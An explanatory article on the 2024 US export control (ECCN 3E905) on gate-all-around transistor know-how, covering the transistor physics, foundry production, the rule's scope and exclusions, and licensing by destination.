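# GAAFET controls: the 2024 US export rule on gate-all-around chip technology

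## What a gate-all-around transistor is and why the United States chose to control it

The GAAFET controls are a United States export rule on the know-how for making gate-all-around transistors, the switches inside the newest generation of logic chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published the rule on 6 September 2024, and it took effect that day. The rule requires companies to get a licence before sending this know-how to any foreign destination, unless one of its exemptions applies. It does not cover finished chips built from gate-all-around transistors, such as phone processors or AI chips, although other US rules may restrict their sale.

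A gate-all-around field-effect transistor (GAAFET) is a type of transistor, a switch for electric current. In a field-effect transistor, current flows through a strip of silicon, the channel, from one terminal (the source) to another (the drain). A very thin insulating layer, the oxide, separates the channel from a third electrode, the gate. The gate's electric field turns the current on and off, while almost no current passes through the gate itself. In a GAAFET, the gate surrounds the channel on every side.

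### How the gate came to surround the channel

For decades the gate lay on top of a flat channel and controlled it from above, which works while the channel is long. *FinFETs and Other Multi-Gate Transistors* (Colinge, 2008) explains that when a shorter channel brings the source and drain close together, their electric fields reach into the channel and weaken the gate's control of it. The transistor then starts to conduct at a lower gate voltage than its designers intended, and a high drain voltage lowers the barrier to current further, so current leaks through when the transistor is supposed to be off.

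Engineers measure part of this problem by the number of millivolts of gate voltage needed to change the leakage current tenfold. A conventional transistor at room temperature needs at least about 60. Suppose a transistor sits 300 millivolts below its threshold when off. At 60 millivolts per tenfold step, the current falls by a factor of 100,000. At 100 millivolts per step, it falls by a factor of only 1,000, so the transistor leaks a hundred times as much. A large chip has billions of transistors.

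Chipmakers first tried to reduce leakage by thinning the oxide and by doping the silicon more heavily, which means adding more impurities to it, but both methods have limits. Colinge put the practical limit of the flat transistor at a gate length of about 20 nm and estimated that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors per chip, would end around 2012 unless chipmakers got past that limit.

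The way past it was more gate. Sekigawa and Hayashi had proposed a transistor with a second gate beneath the channel as early as 1984. The design that manufacturers eventually adopted was the FinFET, in which the silicon stands up as a narrow fin and the gate folds over three of its sides. It carried the industry from the 22 nm node to the 3 nm node, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *New structure transistors for advanced technology node CMOS ICs*. (A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and its number is a label. Wong and Kakushima (2022), in *On the Vertically Stacked Gate-All-Around Nanosheet and Nanowire Transistor Scaling*, estimate the shortest gates at the 5 nm node at 8 to 12 nm.)

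By the 3 nm node the fins had become so thin and tall that current moved through them less easily and individual transistors varied too much. The GAAFET replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets, usually called nanosheets, each surrounded by gate material. Samsung's version, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, has three sheets and a gate 12 nm long.

The United States controls knowledge of the manufacturing sequence. A factory first grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on the wafer and etches them into a fin. It builds a temporary gate across the fin, cuts small recesses into the silicon-germanium, fills these with insulating "inner spacers", and grows the source and drain on either side. Then it removes the temporary gate and etches away the silicon-germanium without harming the silicon, which leaves silicon sheets suspended between the source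 and drain. Finally, it coats every sheet with oxide and fills the gaps with metal. In the nanosheet device that IBM reported in 2017, about 80 per cent of the processes were the same as for a FinFET. The new ones included growing the layers, forming the inner spacers and releasing the sheets.

### What a fourth side buys

A standard formula from the literature on multigate transistors shows how much control each added gate restores:

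λ = √[ (ε_s / (n · ε_ox)) · t_s · t_ox ]

Here λ (lambda) is the scaling length, or natural length, which is roughly how far the fields of the source and drain penetrate the channel, so a small λ is good. The thickness of the silicon channel is t_s, and the thickness of the oxide is t_ox. The permittivities of silicon and oxide, ε_s and ε_ox, measure how each material responds to an electric field. The effective number of gates, n, is one for a flat transistor, three for a FinFET and four for a GAAFET. Zhang and colleagues give the formula in this form, and *Sub-5 nm Gate-All-Around InP Nanowire Transistors Towards High-Performance Devices* (2023) uses the same expression with a factor of 1/3 for the FinFET and 1/4 for the GAAFET. Ferain, Colinge and Colinge (2011), in *Multigate transistors as the future of classical metal–oxide–semiconductor field-effect transistors*, credit a 2004 review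 by Colinge with introducing the concept.

For a channel 5 nm thick, an oxide 1 nm thick and a permittivity ratio of 3, roughly the value for silicon and silicon dioxide, the expression under the root becomes 15/n. Zhang and colleagues add a design rule that λ should be less than a quarter of the gate length, so the minimum workable gate length is 4λ.

| Effective gates (n) | Structure | λ | Shortest gate (4λ) |
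|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flat transistor | 3.9 nm | 15.5 nm |
| 2 | Double gate | 2.7 nm | 11.0 nm |
| 3 | FinFET | 2.2 nm | 8.9 nm |
| 4 | GAAFET | 1.9 nm | 7.7 nm |

The factor of four is a convention. *Prospects of Band Structure Engineering in MXenes for Active Switching MXetronics* gives a looser one, under which a channel two to three times λ is long enough. At three times λ, the FinFET's channel could be as short as 6.7 nm and the GAAFET's as short as 5.8 nm. The ratio between the two designs' minimum channel lengths is the same under either rule.

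Most of the gain came with the FinFET, which cut λ by 42 per cent compared with the flat transistor. Extending the gate from three sides to four cuts λ by another 13 per cent, which allows a shorter gate without thinner silicon. To reach the same λ with a FinFET, a manufacturer would have to thin the fin from 5 nm to 3.75 nm, and carriers lose mobility in silicon that thin.

The formula somewhat overstates the advantage of real nanosheets, because n = 4 suits a channel about as wide as it is thick, and the sheets in commercial chips are wide and flat. Colinge notes that the original gate-all-around device behaved as a double-gate one because its silicon was much wider than it was thick. The effective n of commercial sheets is presumably between two and four. For a round wire, the advantage is larger than the formula suggests. *Analytic Description of Short-Channel Effects* (2000) finds that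 such a device can be 35 per cent shorter than a double-gate one, while the formula gives 29 per cent for n = 4 against n = 2. Production gates are also longer than the formula's minimum, to leave a margin. Zhang and colleagues list gate lengths of 24 to 14 nm for FinFETs and 14 to 10 nm for GAAFETs. Researchers have reported shorter gates. *Electron transport in a 1.6 nm-thick double-gated (100) silicon nanosheet* (2026) cites a 2024 conference paper on a 6 nm gate in RibbonFET, Intel's name for its GAAFET. Such a gate would need a sheet only 3 nm thick by the four-λ rule, assuming the same oxide.

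Stacking also gives more current from the same area of chip. Current flows along the surfaces that the gate covers, so it depends on their total width. Wong and Kakushima compare a fin 80 nm tall with a stack of the same height that holds five sheets, each 6 nm thick. If both are 20 nm wide, their formulas give 180 nm of channel width for the fin and 280 nm for the stack. If both are 10 nm wide, each has 170 nm. In general, the sheets provide more channel width only when they are wider than the gaps between them. Wong and Kakushima doubt that those gaps can shrink below about 8 nm, since oxide and metal have to fit inside. They concluded in 2022 that nanosheets would not scale better than FinFETs as transistors approach the limits of shrinking. But their argument is mostly about area. They accept that a gate on all sides gives the best control over leakage, and the leading manufacturers have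 adopted the design.

### What the manufacturers state, and what is in production

TSMC of Taiwan, the largest contract chipmaker, kept the FinFET through its 3 nm generation and switched to nanosheets at 2 nm, the node it calls N2. The N2 figures below come from Tom's Hardware's report when production began, and the others come from TSMC's own description of its processes.

| Node | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
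|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E (3 nm FinFET) | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 15% higher |
| N2P (improved N2) | N3E (3 nm FinFET) | 18% higher | 36% lower | 15% higher |
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | up to 10% higher |
| A14 | N2 | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower | over 20% higher (logic only) |

Only the first two rows compare a GAAFET with a FinFET, and even there the transistor explains only part of the difference, because a new node changes many things at once. Much of A16's gain comes from a new way of delivering power through the back of the chip. Still, the power saving in the first two rows is about twice the density gain, as one would expect from a switch that leaks less and can run at a lower voltage. Zhang and colleagues put the supply voltage at 0.9 to 0.7 volts for FinFETs and 0.7 to 0.6 for GAAFETs. The energy of each switching event is roughly proportional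 to the square of the voltage, so a drop from 0.7 to 0.6 volts would by itself cut that energy by about 27 per cent.

Samsung was the first to adopt gate-all-around transistors, using them in its 3 nm chips. DatacenterDynamics reports the company's claim that this reduced area by up to 45 per cent. The figure can't be used to compare Samsung with TSMC, since each company measures against its own earlier processes and, as Wong and Kakushima point out, node numbers from different foundries are not directly comparable. Intel makes its version, RibbonFET, on a node it calls 18A. Samsung and Intel have both had trouble with yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. After TSMC's launch, Liang judged in *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA* that these problems left TSMC as the only supplier of 2 nm chips to outside customers.

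TSMC started volume production of N2 in the last quarter of 2025. By July 2026, customers had submitted four times as many finished designs for N2 as they had for 3 nm at the same stage, Wang reported in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (2026). N2 already made up 3 per cent of the company's wafer revenue, according to MADBOXPC's *TSMC acelera el despliegue de su proceso de 2 nm* (2026). TSMC aimed to have A16 ready for production in 2026 and plans A14 for 2028.

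### Why Washington singled it out

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. Each entry in the regulations' Commerce Control List has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry for GAAFET know-how is 3E905. The 3 stands for electronics and the E for "technology", which in these regulations means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The 9 places the entry in a series that BIS opened in September 2024 for items that the United States controls in step with partner governments, ahead of any formal multilateral agreement.

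The plan had become public three months earlier, on 11 June 2024, when Bloomberg published *US Weighs More Limits on China's Access to Chips Needed for AI* (Hawkins and King, 2024). The report brought "gate all-around" into the debate over AI chips. Its unnamed sources said officials wanted to make it harder for China to assemble the computing systems that AI models need, and to restrict access to a young technology before it was commercialised.

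It was already a little late for the second aim, because Samsung had been making 3 nm gate-all-around chips before the report appeared. The rule was still early enough for TSMC, coming more than a year before volume production of N2. Acting at that stage makes some sense, because once a process runs in several factories, many engineers and equipment suppliers know how it works, and a licence requirement can protect less of that knowledge.

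In June, the scope of the rule was unclear. BIS had sent a draft to a technical advisory committee, a panel of industry experts that comments on technical parameters, and industry officials had criticised the first version as overly broad, according to the full text reprinted by the trade journal AJOT. Hawkins and King could not establish whether the rule would only hinder China from developing its own GAAFET chips or would also stop foreign companies from selling such chips to Chinese manufacturers. Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* feared a broader rule that would bar TSMC and Samsung from making advanced chips for Chinese clients. One of Bloomberg's sources expected the rule to focus on the technology needed to make GAAFET chips rather than ban the chips outright, and the September 2024 rule did so.

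The published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), gives three reasons for 3E905. Chips made with GAAFETs are more efficient and capable than those with earlier structures. The agency expects them to tolerate radiation better. Their lower power consumption enables "faster and more robust artificial intelligence and other military and commercial applications". The passage does not mention China, though the rule's licensing policy treats it as a country of concern.

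The manufacturers' figures support the claim about efficiency, which matters for AI because electricity limits how many chips a data centre can run. TSMC states that N2P does the same work with 36 per cent less power, which would let a fixed supply power at most about 1.5 times as many chips. The actual gain would be smaller because memory, networking and cooling also draw power and do not improve at the same rate. The same saving also lengthens a phone's battery life, so efficiency is a reason to call the technology important but does little to separate military uses from commercial ones.

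Radiation tolerance has a closer link to weapons and satellites, where stray particles can corrupt or destroy a circuit. BIS stated this reason as an expectation, and that caution seems right. The preface to Colinge's book calls multigate transistors' resistance to radiation exceptional and suggests that they could become the standard for hardened electronics. But the chapter supporting that remark covers transistors built on a buried layer of insulator, which itself affects how radiation disturbs a circuit. Nanosheet transistors on ordinary silicon wafers lack that layer, so the older results apply to them only in part.

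None of these reasons explains why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control know-how. It may have done so because a factory that can already make FinFETs has most of the processes for a GAAFET and only needs to master a few new ones. The hardest of these to improvise is probably the sideways etch that removes silicon-germanium and spares the silicon. In the same rule, BIS put certain etching machines under a worldwide licence requirement, explaining that GAAFETs need highly selective lateral etching. The United States had also restricted design software for GAAFET chips since 2022.

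The science was never secret. Zhang and colleagues, whose review sets out the whole sequence, work at the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, which has built its own stacked nanosheet transistors. But a laboratory device is a long way from a product. Samsung and Intel know the structure as well as anyone and still struggled to make it at good yield. They presumably lack some of TSMC's detailed process knowledge, such as which gas to use, at what pressure and temperature, and for how long, at each of hundreds of steps. Companies keep that knowledge to themselves, and 3E905 expressly names such "process recipes".

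## How to tell whether a piece of chipmaking knowledge is covered

Entry 3E905 requires a licence to send GAAFET know-how out of the United States, or from one foreign country to another, only if the information meets three conditions, which can be checked in order. It must be subject to the Export Administration Regulations, it must be "required" to develop or produce gate-all-around structures at a wafer production facility, and it must not fall under an exclusion. Information outside 3E905 may still need a licence under another entry.

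### Whether the regulations apply at all

BIS's *Interactive EAR* sets out a control list of commodities, software and technology, but the list covers only items that are "subject to the EAR". Information is subject to the EAR if it originated in the United States, wherever it is now, or if it is located there, whoever developed it. Under the de minimis rule, foreign technology mixed with controlled US technology is also subject to the EAR if the US share exceeds a set fraction of the value, usually 25 per cent. The foreign direct product rules cover certain items that companies abroad make directly from specified US technology or software. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended these rules to more chipmaking equipment.

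The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the US industry's trade body, pointed out in its comments on the GAAFET rule that items subject to the EAR because of their link to the United States remain so after export to an allied country. A company there therefore needs a licence to send them on to a country outside the allied groups.

This question matters a lot for GAAFETs because much of the best know-how isn't American. If TSMC's engineers develop a recipe in Taiwan, 3E905 applies to it only through one of the links above, or once TSMC brings it to a plant in the United States. If a US equipment maker develops a recipe and shares it with TSMC, the recipe remains subject to the EAR in Taiwan. Many recipes probably combine US and foreign work, since chipmakers tune their processes together with the companies that build the machines.

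Published information falls outside the EAR, even if it is useful to a chipmaker. Information counts as published if the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, for example from a library, an open website or an open conference. The results of fundamental research also fall outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. The regulations define fundamental research as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. But a company's secret recipe stays controlled when the company shares it with a university for such research.

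### What the entry covers

3E905 covers "technology" for the "development" or "production" of integrated circuits or devices that use GAAFET structures. The EAR defines all three quoted terms. "Development" means every stage before serial production, including design, prototypes and pilot production. "Production" means every stage of manufacture, including inspection and testing.

The entry also refers to the General Technology Note, which limits control to "required" technology. The EAR define this as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the controlled characteristics. In 3E905, the controlled characteristic is the transistor's structure. BIS used this to distinguish the entry from two older ones, 3E001 and 3E002, which cover technology for certain chips whatever kind of transistor they contain.

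3E905 does not cover everything in a GAAFET factory, where most processes are the same as for a FinFET. The few new steps, such as releasing the sheets, clearly relate to the fourth side of the gate, but a recipe for the copper wiring above the transistors does not.

Some steps, such as removing the temporary gate, fall between these cases because both designs need them but a manufacturer may have adapted them. A note limits the entry to process technology "exclusively" for GAAFET structures, which suggests that a recipe already in use on a FinFET line is not covered. However, the EAR's definition of "required" allows different products to share required technology. A recipe that a company has changed to suit nanosheets is probably covered, and a cautious exporter would treat it as covered.

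The entry names process recipes, which BIS defines as "a set of conditions and parameters for a particular process step". The settings for a single step are therefore enough to fall under the control, so an exporter can't avoid it by sending the process one step at a time.

The note that contains the word "exclusively" also limits the entry to work "at a semiconductor wafer production facility". BIS did not define that phrase. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected and asked for a definition that specifies how many wafers a facility must produce in a given period. The phrase is hard to apply to research centres and pilot lines, which process real wafers on commercial machines but sell few or no chips. The entry covers development, and the EAR's definition of development includes pilot production, so a pilot line presumably counts. It is less clear whether a university cleanroom that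 makes a handful of test devices does. A minimum output would settle such cases, but a recipe would then be controlled at a facility just above the threshold and uncontrolled at one just below it, even though it is equally useful at both.

BIS does not appear to have changed the entry in response. *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the control list, still had the 2024 heading and the same undefined phrase in late October 2026. The association had also suggested that BIS could answer in its published guidance, but it is unclear whether it has.

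The unofficial copy lists one amendment after the original rule, a notice with "Correction" in its title. Such notices usually fix drafting errors, but an exporter should check the official text. BIS did not mention 3E905 in its summary of a much larger change to the chip rules, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### What the entry leaves out

The exclusions mostly protect chip design, memory manufacture and the servicing of machines.

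3E905 does not cover a chip's layout file, which records the shapes that the factory will print on each layer, or the software and other technology used to produce that file. Without this exclusion, it would be unclear whether 3E905 covered them, because the EAR's definition of "development" includes layouts.

Most process design kits are also not covered. A process design kit is software that a chipmaker gives customers so that their designs follow the rules of its manufacturing process. It describes what the factory can make without explaining how. The exclusion does not apply if the kit includes libraries for items in 3A001, an entry that covers some of the most sensitive chips, including certain radiation-hardened ones.

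The exclusion for memory depends on the direction of the channel. In 3D NAND, the flash memory in solid-state drives, the channel stands upright and passes through a stack of gates, each of which surrounds it. That makes it a gate-all-around transistor, but BIS explained that it never intended to control this kind and excluded "vertical GAAFET architectures". Engineers often describe nanosheets as "vertically stacked", but the exclusion doesn't apply to them, because the sheets lie flat and current runs along them parallel to the wafer. If it did, there would be almost nothing left for the entry to cover. BIS gives 3D NAND only as an example, so on the plain wording the exclusion would also apply to a logic transistor with an upright channel, a design that IBM and Samsung announced in 2021.

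Finally, 3E905 does not apply to tool qualification or maintenance. Qualification means testing that a newly installed machine meets its specification. An equipment maker's engineer may have to run a recipe to do this, which the exclusion allows. It is less clear whether the exclusion still applies if the engineer stays on and improves the recipe until it releases nanosheets at good yield, because that work looks like process development, which 3E905 covers.

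### Five cases

| Case | Covered by 3E905? | Reason | Other controls to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US company's etch recipe for releasing nanosheets | Yes | It is a process recipe for a step that FinFETs do not need | 3E905 already applies |
| The layout file of a chip designed for a GAAFET node | No | The entry excludes layout files | 3E001, if the chip is a controlled AI chip |
| A paper presented at an open conference | No | Published information is not subject to the EAR | None |
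| A process for making 3D NAND memory | No | The channel is vertical | Rules on supplying advanced chip factories in China |
| A finished AI chip made on a GAAFET node | No | A chip is a commodity, and 3E905 covers technology | 3A090, if the chip is powerful enough |

Small changes in the facts can reverse these answers. Suppose the conference paper reports that a certain gas removes silicon-germanium and spares silicon, and its author then tells a colleague over dinner the pressure and timing that the company uses in production. Those settings are still unpublished, even though the paper is public. But if the company publishes the whole recipe in the paper, the recipe is no longer subject to the EAR.

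The memory process falls outside the rule because its channel is vertical, not because it makes memory. If a manufacturer used flat nanosheets in a memory chip's control circuits, the recipes for those transistors would be covered.

An answer of "no" also doesn't mean that a company may send the item to China. A separate rule requires a licence to send anything subject to the EAR to a Chinese factory that makes "advanced-node" chips. These include logic chips with FinFETs or GAAFETs and NAND memory with at least 128 layers. The rule grew out of the controls of October 2022. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency imposed those controls to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance.

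### What other entries cover

Several entries cover the tools and products on either side of the know-how in 3E905.

| Entry | What it covers | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|
| 3D006 | Design software for chips with GAAFETs | Software |
| 3B001.c.1.a and c.1.c | Certain etching machines | Commodity |
| 3B001.q | Certain masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography | Commodity |
| 3B903 and 3D907 | Microscopes and software for copying a chip's layout | Commodity and software |
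| 3A090 | Powerful AI chips, whatever their transistors | Commodity |

The control on design software is the oldest GAAFET-specific control. It came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common export controls for arms and for civilian goods with military uses. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies* traces it to the group's December 2021 meeting. BIS (2022) adopted the control in an August 2022 rule, and it took effect on 14 October. It applies to software specially designed to develop chips with "any" GAAFET structure, so it seems to lack the exception for vertical transistors. A company may therefore need a licence to export the design program but not, under 3E905, the layout file its engineers produce with it.

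Along with 3E905, BIS put two kinds of etching machine under worldwide control. Both already needed a licence for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Isotropic machines etch in all directions, which allows the sideways etch that releases the sheets. Anisotropic machines etch straight down and produce the clean vertical edges that advanced chips need. BIS considers both necessary for GAAFETs but acknowledges that anisotropic etching is also important for FinFETs. The control on machines is therefore wider than the one on know-how and also affects factories that have no plans to make GAAFETs. It extends to the software that runs the machines and the technology for building them.

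The 2024 rule also covers masks, the patterned plates a factory uses to print a layout on the wafer. 3E905 does not cover a layout file, but a mask made from it for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the printing method for the finest features, may need a licence for every destination. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that, oddly, masks for the sensitive chips in 3A001 face a lighter requirement than masks for chips outside that entry, and asked BIS to apply the lighter requirement to both.

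A buyer can also study a finished chip under a suitable electron microscope to see its layout and the shape of its transistors. BIS placed export controls on microscopes designed for this work and on software that turns their images back into a layout file, but it exempted microscopes designed to accept the standard wafer carriers that factories use. Even perfect images would not show the process recipes, so selling a chip does not transfer the know-how for making it.

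The United States controls AI chips according to their computing power. The main entry, 3A090, uses "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A score of 4,800 is enough for control under 3A090.a, and a dense chip can qualify with less. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, scores about 16,000, so it needs a licence for China even though it uses FinFETs, which are a generation older than GAAFETs. A phone processor made on TSMC's N2 uses GAAFETs but would normally score far too low to qualify.

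### Foundries that make chips for Chinese clients

3E905 does not bar TSMC and Samsung from making advanced chips for Chinese clients, though some analysts feared in June 2024 that it would. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, gives its client a process design kit, and the client sends back a layout file. The foundry makes the chips in its own factory with its own recipes and delivers them to the client. The kit normally falls outside 3E905, as do the layout and the chips, and the client never receives the recipes. The entry would apply if the foundry used know-how subject to the EAR to help the client set up a GAAFET production line in China.

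The restrictions foundries face on Chinese orders come from the rules on AI chips, which apply abroad through a foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips. A foundry can't always tell what a customer will do with a chip, and the customer may hide who is behind the order. BIS dealt with this in January 2025 by adding a presumption to 3A090.a (Federal Register, 2025). When a foundry or packaging company exports any logic chip with FinFETs or GAAFETs, it has to presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless it can show otherwise.

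ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* lists three ways to overcome the presumption that a chip exceeds the performance limits. First, a designer that BIS has approved, or that qualifies as "authorised", can state that the chip falls below the limits. Second, a foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). Third, a packaging company on BIS's approved list can attest to the number of transistors.

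BIS says the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reduced these options for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. Those places now include China and five countries that BIS considers a high diversion risk: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and the remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A low transistor count will therefore no longer be enough for some customers.

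*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that BIS has sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies, which chipmakers had used to handle orders from third countries quickly. BIS aims to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies elsewhere. The change could harm Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies, according to the article.

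The analysts' fear has thus partly come true, though through other means. A Chinese designer without approval now finds it harder to order an advanced chip from a foreign foundry than it did in June 2024, whether the chip uses FinFETs or GAAFETs. A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption may still apply for a licence, so this isn't a complete ban.

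## How to tell who may receive the technology

The worldwide licence requirement for 3E905 is unusually broad. Companies need a licence even for Canada, unless an exemption applies, whereas the stricter of the two ordinary national security controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* requires none for Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom.

How BIS treats an application depends on the destination's country group, one of the lists into which the EAR sort countries. Group A:1 holds the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Malta, Russia and Ukraine, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Groups A:5 and A:6 hold allies and partners, including South Korea and Japan in A:5 and Taiwan in A:6. Group D:1 holds countries that raise national security concerns, and D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo. China is in both D:1 and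 D:5.

BIS presumes that it will approve applications for countries in Country Groups A:1, A:5 and A:6 and deny those for countries in D:1 and D:5. It decides case by case for all other countries, such as Malaysia, considering whether the transfer could add to the military potential of a D:1 or D:5 country or destabilise the region. Neither presumption guarantees the outcome, as reviewers also consider the end user, the intended use and whether the same technology is freely available abroad. If two policies apply to one application, BIS follows the more restrictive one.

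The regulation applies the presumption of approval to all three country groups, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation at the front of the 2024 rule mentions it only for A:1. The Semiconductor Industry Association described the policy the same way in its comments. The explanation has no legal force, so the regulation's wording applies. The difference matters for Taiwan, which is in A:6 but not A:1 and would get only a case-by-case review if the presumption were limited to A:1. The government's online copy of the regulation, the eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, still listed all three groups in June 2026.

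### Countries with controls of their own

License Exception IEC, short for "Implemented Export Controls", removes the need for a licence if the recipient is in a country that has adopted an equivalent control on the same item. A company checks a table that BIS publishes and can then proceed without applying for the exception. The exception also allows transfers among and within the listed countries, so an Italian company could pass a US recipe to a Japanese one.

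| Eligible for 3E905 from | Countries |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, United Kingdom |
| 17 September 2024 | Denmark, Finland, Japan |
| 1 November 2024 | Norway |
| 2 December 2024 | Netherlands, Slovenia |

These dates come from the December 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), so an exporter should check for a later one. Eligibility varies by item. The table lists New Zealand for quantum computers and certain etching machines, for example, but not for GAAFET technology. A country that passes a control becomes eligible only when BIS adds it to the table. Because a dated version of the table is part of the regulation, the Director of the Federal Register has to approve the change, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated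 License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) illustrates.

The exception does not cover South Korea or Taiwan, home to Samsung and TSMC, two of the three companies that manufacture GAAFET chips at scale. It is therefore most useful for exchanges with equipment makers, many of which are in Japan and the Netherlands, and does not help a US company that wants to work with Samsung or TSMC in their home countries.

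The table is also a fair guide to which governments control GAAFET know-how themselves, since BIS lists only countries whose technical parameters "substantially align" with its own. By December 2024 BIS had listed thirteen foreign countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom and eight of the European Union's 27 members. South Korea and Taiwan were not listed because BIS had not recognised an equivalent control on this item, though they may still protect such know-how.

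The eight EU members adopted national controls before the EU did. The law firm Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls* reports that an updated EU list took effect on 15 November 2025 and that it goes beyond what the multilateral regimes have agreed, for instance on quantum computing equipment. If the list includes GAAFET know-how, all 27 EU members now have to control it. That would matter most for Belgium, where the chip research centre imec is based. But a US company would still need a licence or another authorisation to send a recipe to Belgium until BIS added the country to its table.

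### Why the controls did not go through Wassenaar

Countries usually adopt shared export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and BIS cited the US law that describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind. But all members must agree to add an item to the arrangement's control list, so Russia, as a member, can veto an addition. BIS did not mention this veto in the rule. It stated only that the arrangement had not yet adopted these controls and that the United States would pursue their addition, as the law requires.

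Wassenaar members agreed on a related control, covering GAAFET design software, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The timing suggests why they did not also agree on the control on know-how. Since the invasion, Russia has had little reason to help its adversaries tighten technology controls, and they have had little wish to bargain with it. Countries that wanted the control on know-how could adopt the same text at home without going through Wassenaar, which is roughly what they did.

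BIS controls 3E905 on two legal grounds, national security and regional stability. For items on the Wassenaar list, it generally relies on national security alone. It added regional stability for the 2024 items because no regime had agreed to them, and the United States can act on that ground by itself.

Acting outside the Wassenaar Arrangement was quicker, but the result is uneven because each government decides which items to adopt. By December 2024 BIS recognised thirteen foreign countries for GAAFET know-how but only five for the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography: Italy, the United Kingdom, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. Agreement at Wassenaar would also have left a large gap, because Taiwan is not a member.

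### Work with partners that began before the rule

For companies in South Korea and Taiwan, the main relief is a general licence, which authorises a class of transfers without an application. It allows a company to send 3E905 know-how to end users in A:5 or A:6 countries for developing or producing chips, provided that work began on or before 6 September 2024. BIS wanted to avoid disrupting existing collaboration with partners. Companies that use the licence must keep records and report to BIS each year.

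| Recipient's location | Relevant groups | Work begun by 6 September 2024 | Work begun later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A:1, A:5 | License Exception IEC | License Exception IEC |
| South Korea | A:1, A:5 | General licence | Individual licence, approval presumed |
| Taiwan | A:6 | General licence | Individual licence, approval presumed |
| Malaysia | None | Individual licence, case by case | Individual licence, case by case |
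| China | D:1, D:5 | Individual licence, denial presumed | Individual licence, denial presumed |

Suppose that in 2023 a US equipment maker and a Taiwanese chipmaker began developing an etch for releasing nanosheets. The US company may keep sending its recipes to Taiwan under the general licence. It would lose that right if the chipmaker appeared on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need special licences, or if the US company knew of certain prohibited uses.

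The general licence doesn't apply to a project the same two companies start in 2026, and Taiwan is not on the IEC table, so the US company has to apply for an individual licence before it sends anything. It will probably get one, but it has to wait, and BIS may attach conditions.

It can be hard to tell when an old project has become a new one. This matters because the general licence depends on when "that" development or production began, not on how long the partners have known each other. If the partners began developing a 2 nm process in 2023 and now adapt the etch for the next node, they could argue that the development never stopped. But a parallel general licence for foreign employees (described below) expressly includes "future advancements or versions" of the technology, and the one for partners has no such phrase, which weakens their argument. A cautious company would apply for a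 licence at the start of a new node. If a new node does count as a new project, the general licence will become much less useful as the industry moves to processes whose development began after September 2024.

One of the general licence's limits also has a drafting problem. A company may not use the licence for certain items that it develops or produces at the direction of a firm that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1 or D:5 country. But the text identifies those items only by reference to another paragraph, which is empty in the copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736* current in May 2026. Read literally, the limit no longer restricts anything, but a company would be unwise to rely on that reading when working for a Chinese customer.

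### Transfers within one company

The cut-off date applies even to transfers within a company. Suppose TSMC starts work on a new nanosheet recipe at a plant in the United States in 2026 and wants to send it to its engineers in Taiwan. TSMC needs a licence because the recipe is in the United States.

The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS in November 2024 to drop the date for such cases. Under its proposal, the general licence would cover any transfer to or within A:5 and A:6 countries between affiliates of a company headquartered in the United States or one of those countries. The association argued that this would not raise the risk of diversion to China and would save companies and officials a good deal of work. The general licence still had its original wording in May 2026.

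The request is somewhat persuasive, because BIS presumes that it will approve these applications anyway. It is less clear how much work the change would save. BIS estimated that the whole 2024 rule, which also covers quantum computers and metal 3D printers, would add about 800 submissions of all kinds, at roughly half an hour for each electronic application form. That estimate leaves out the time a company spends waiting and preparing technical descriptions, which is probably the larger burden. An individual licence also lets BIS review a new project and set conditions before the know-how leaves the country, which an annual report can't do.

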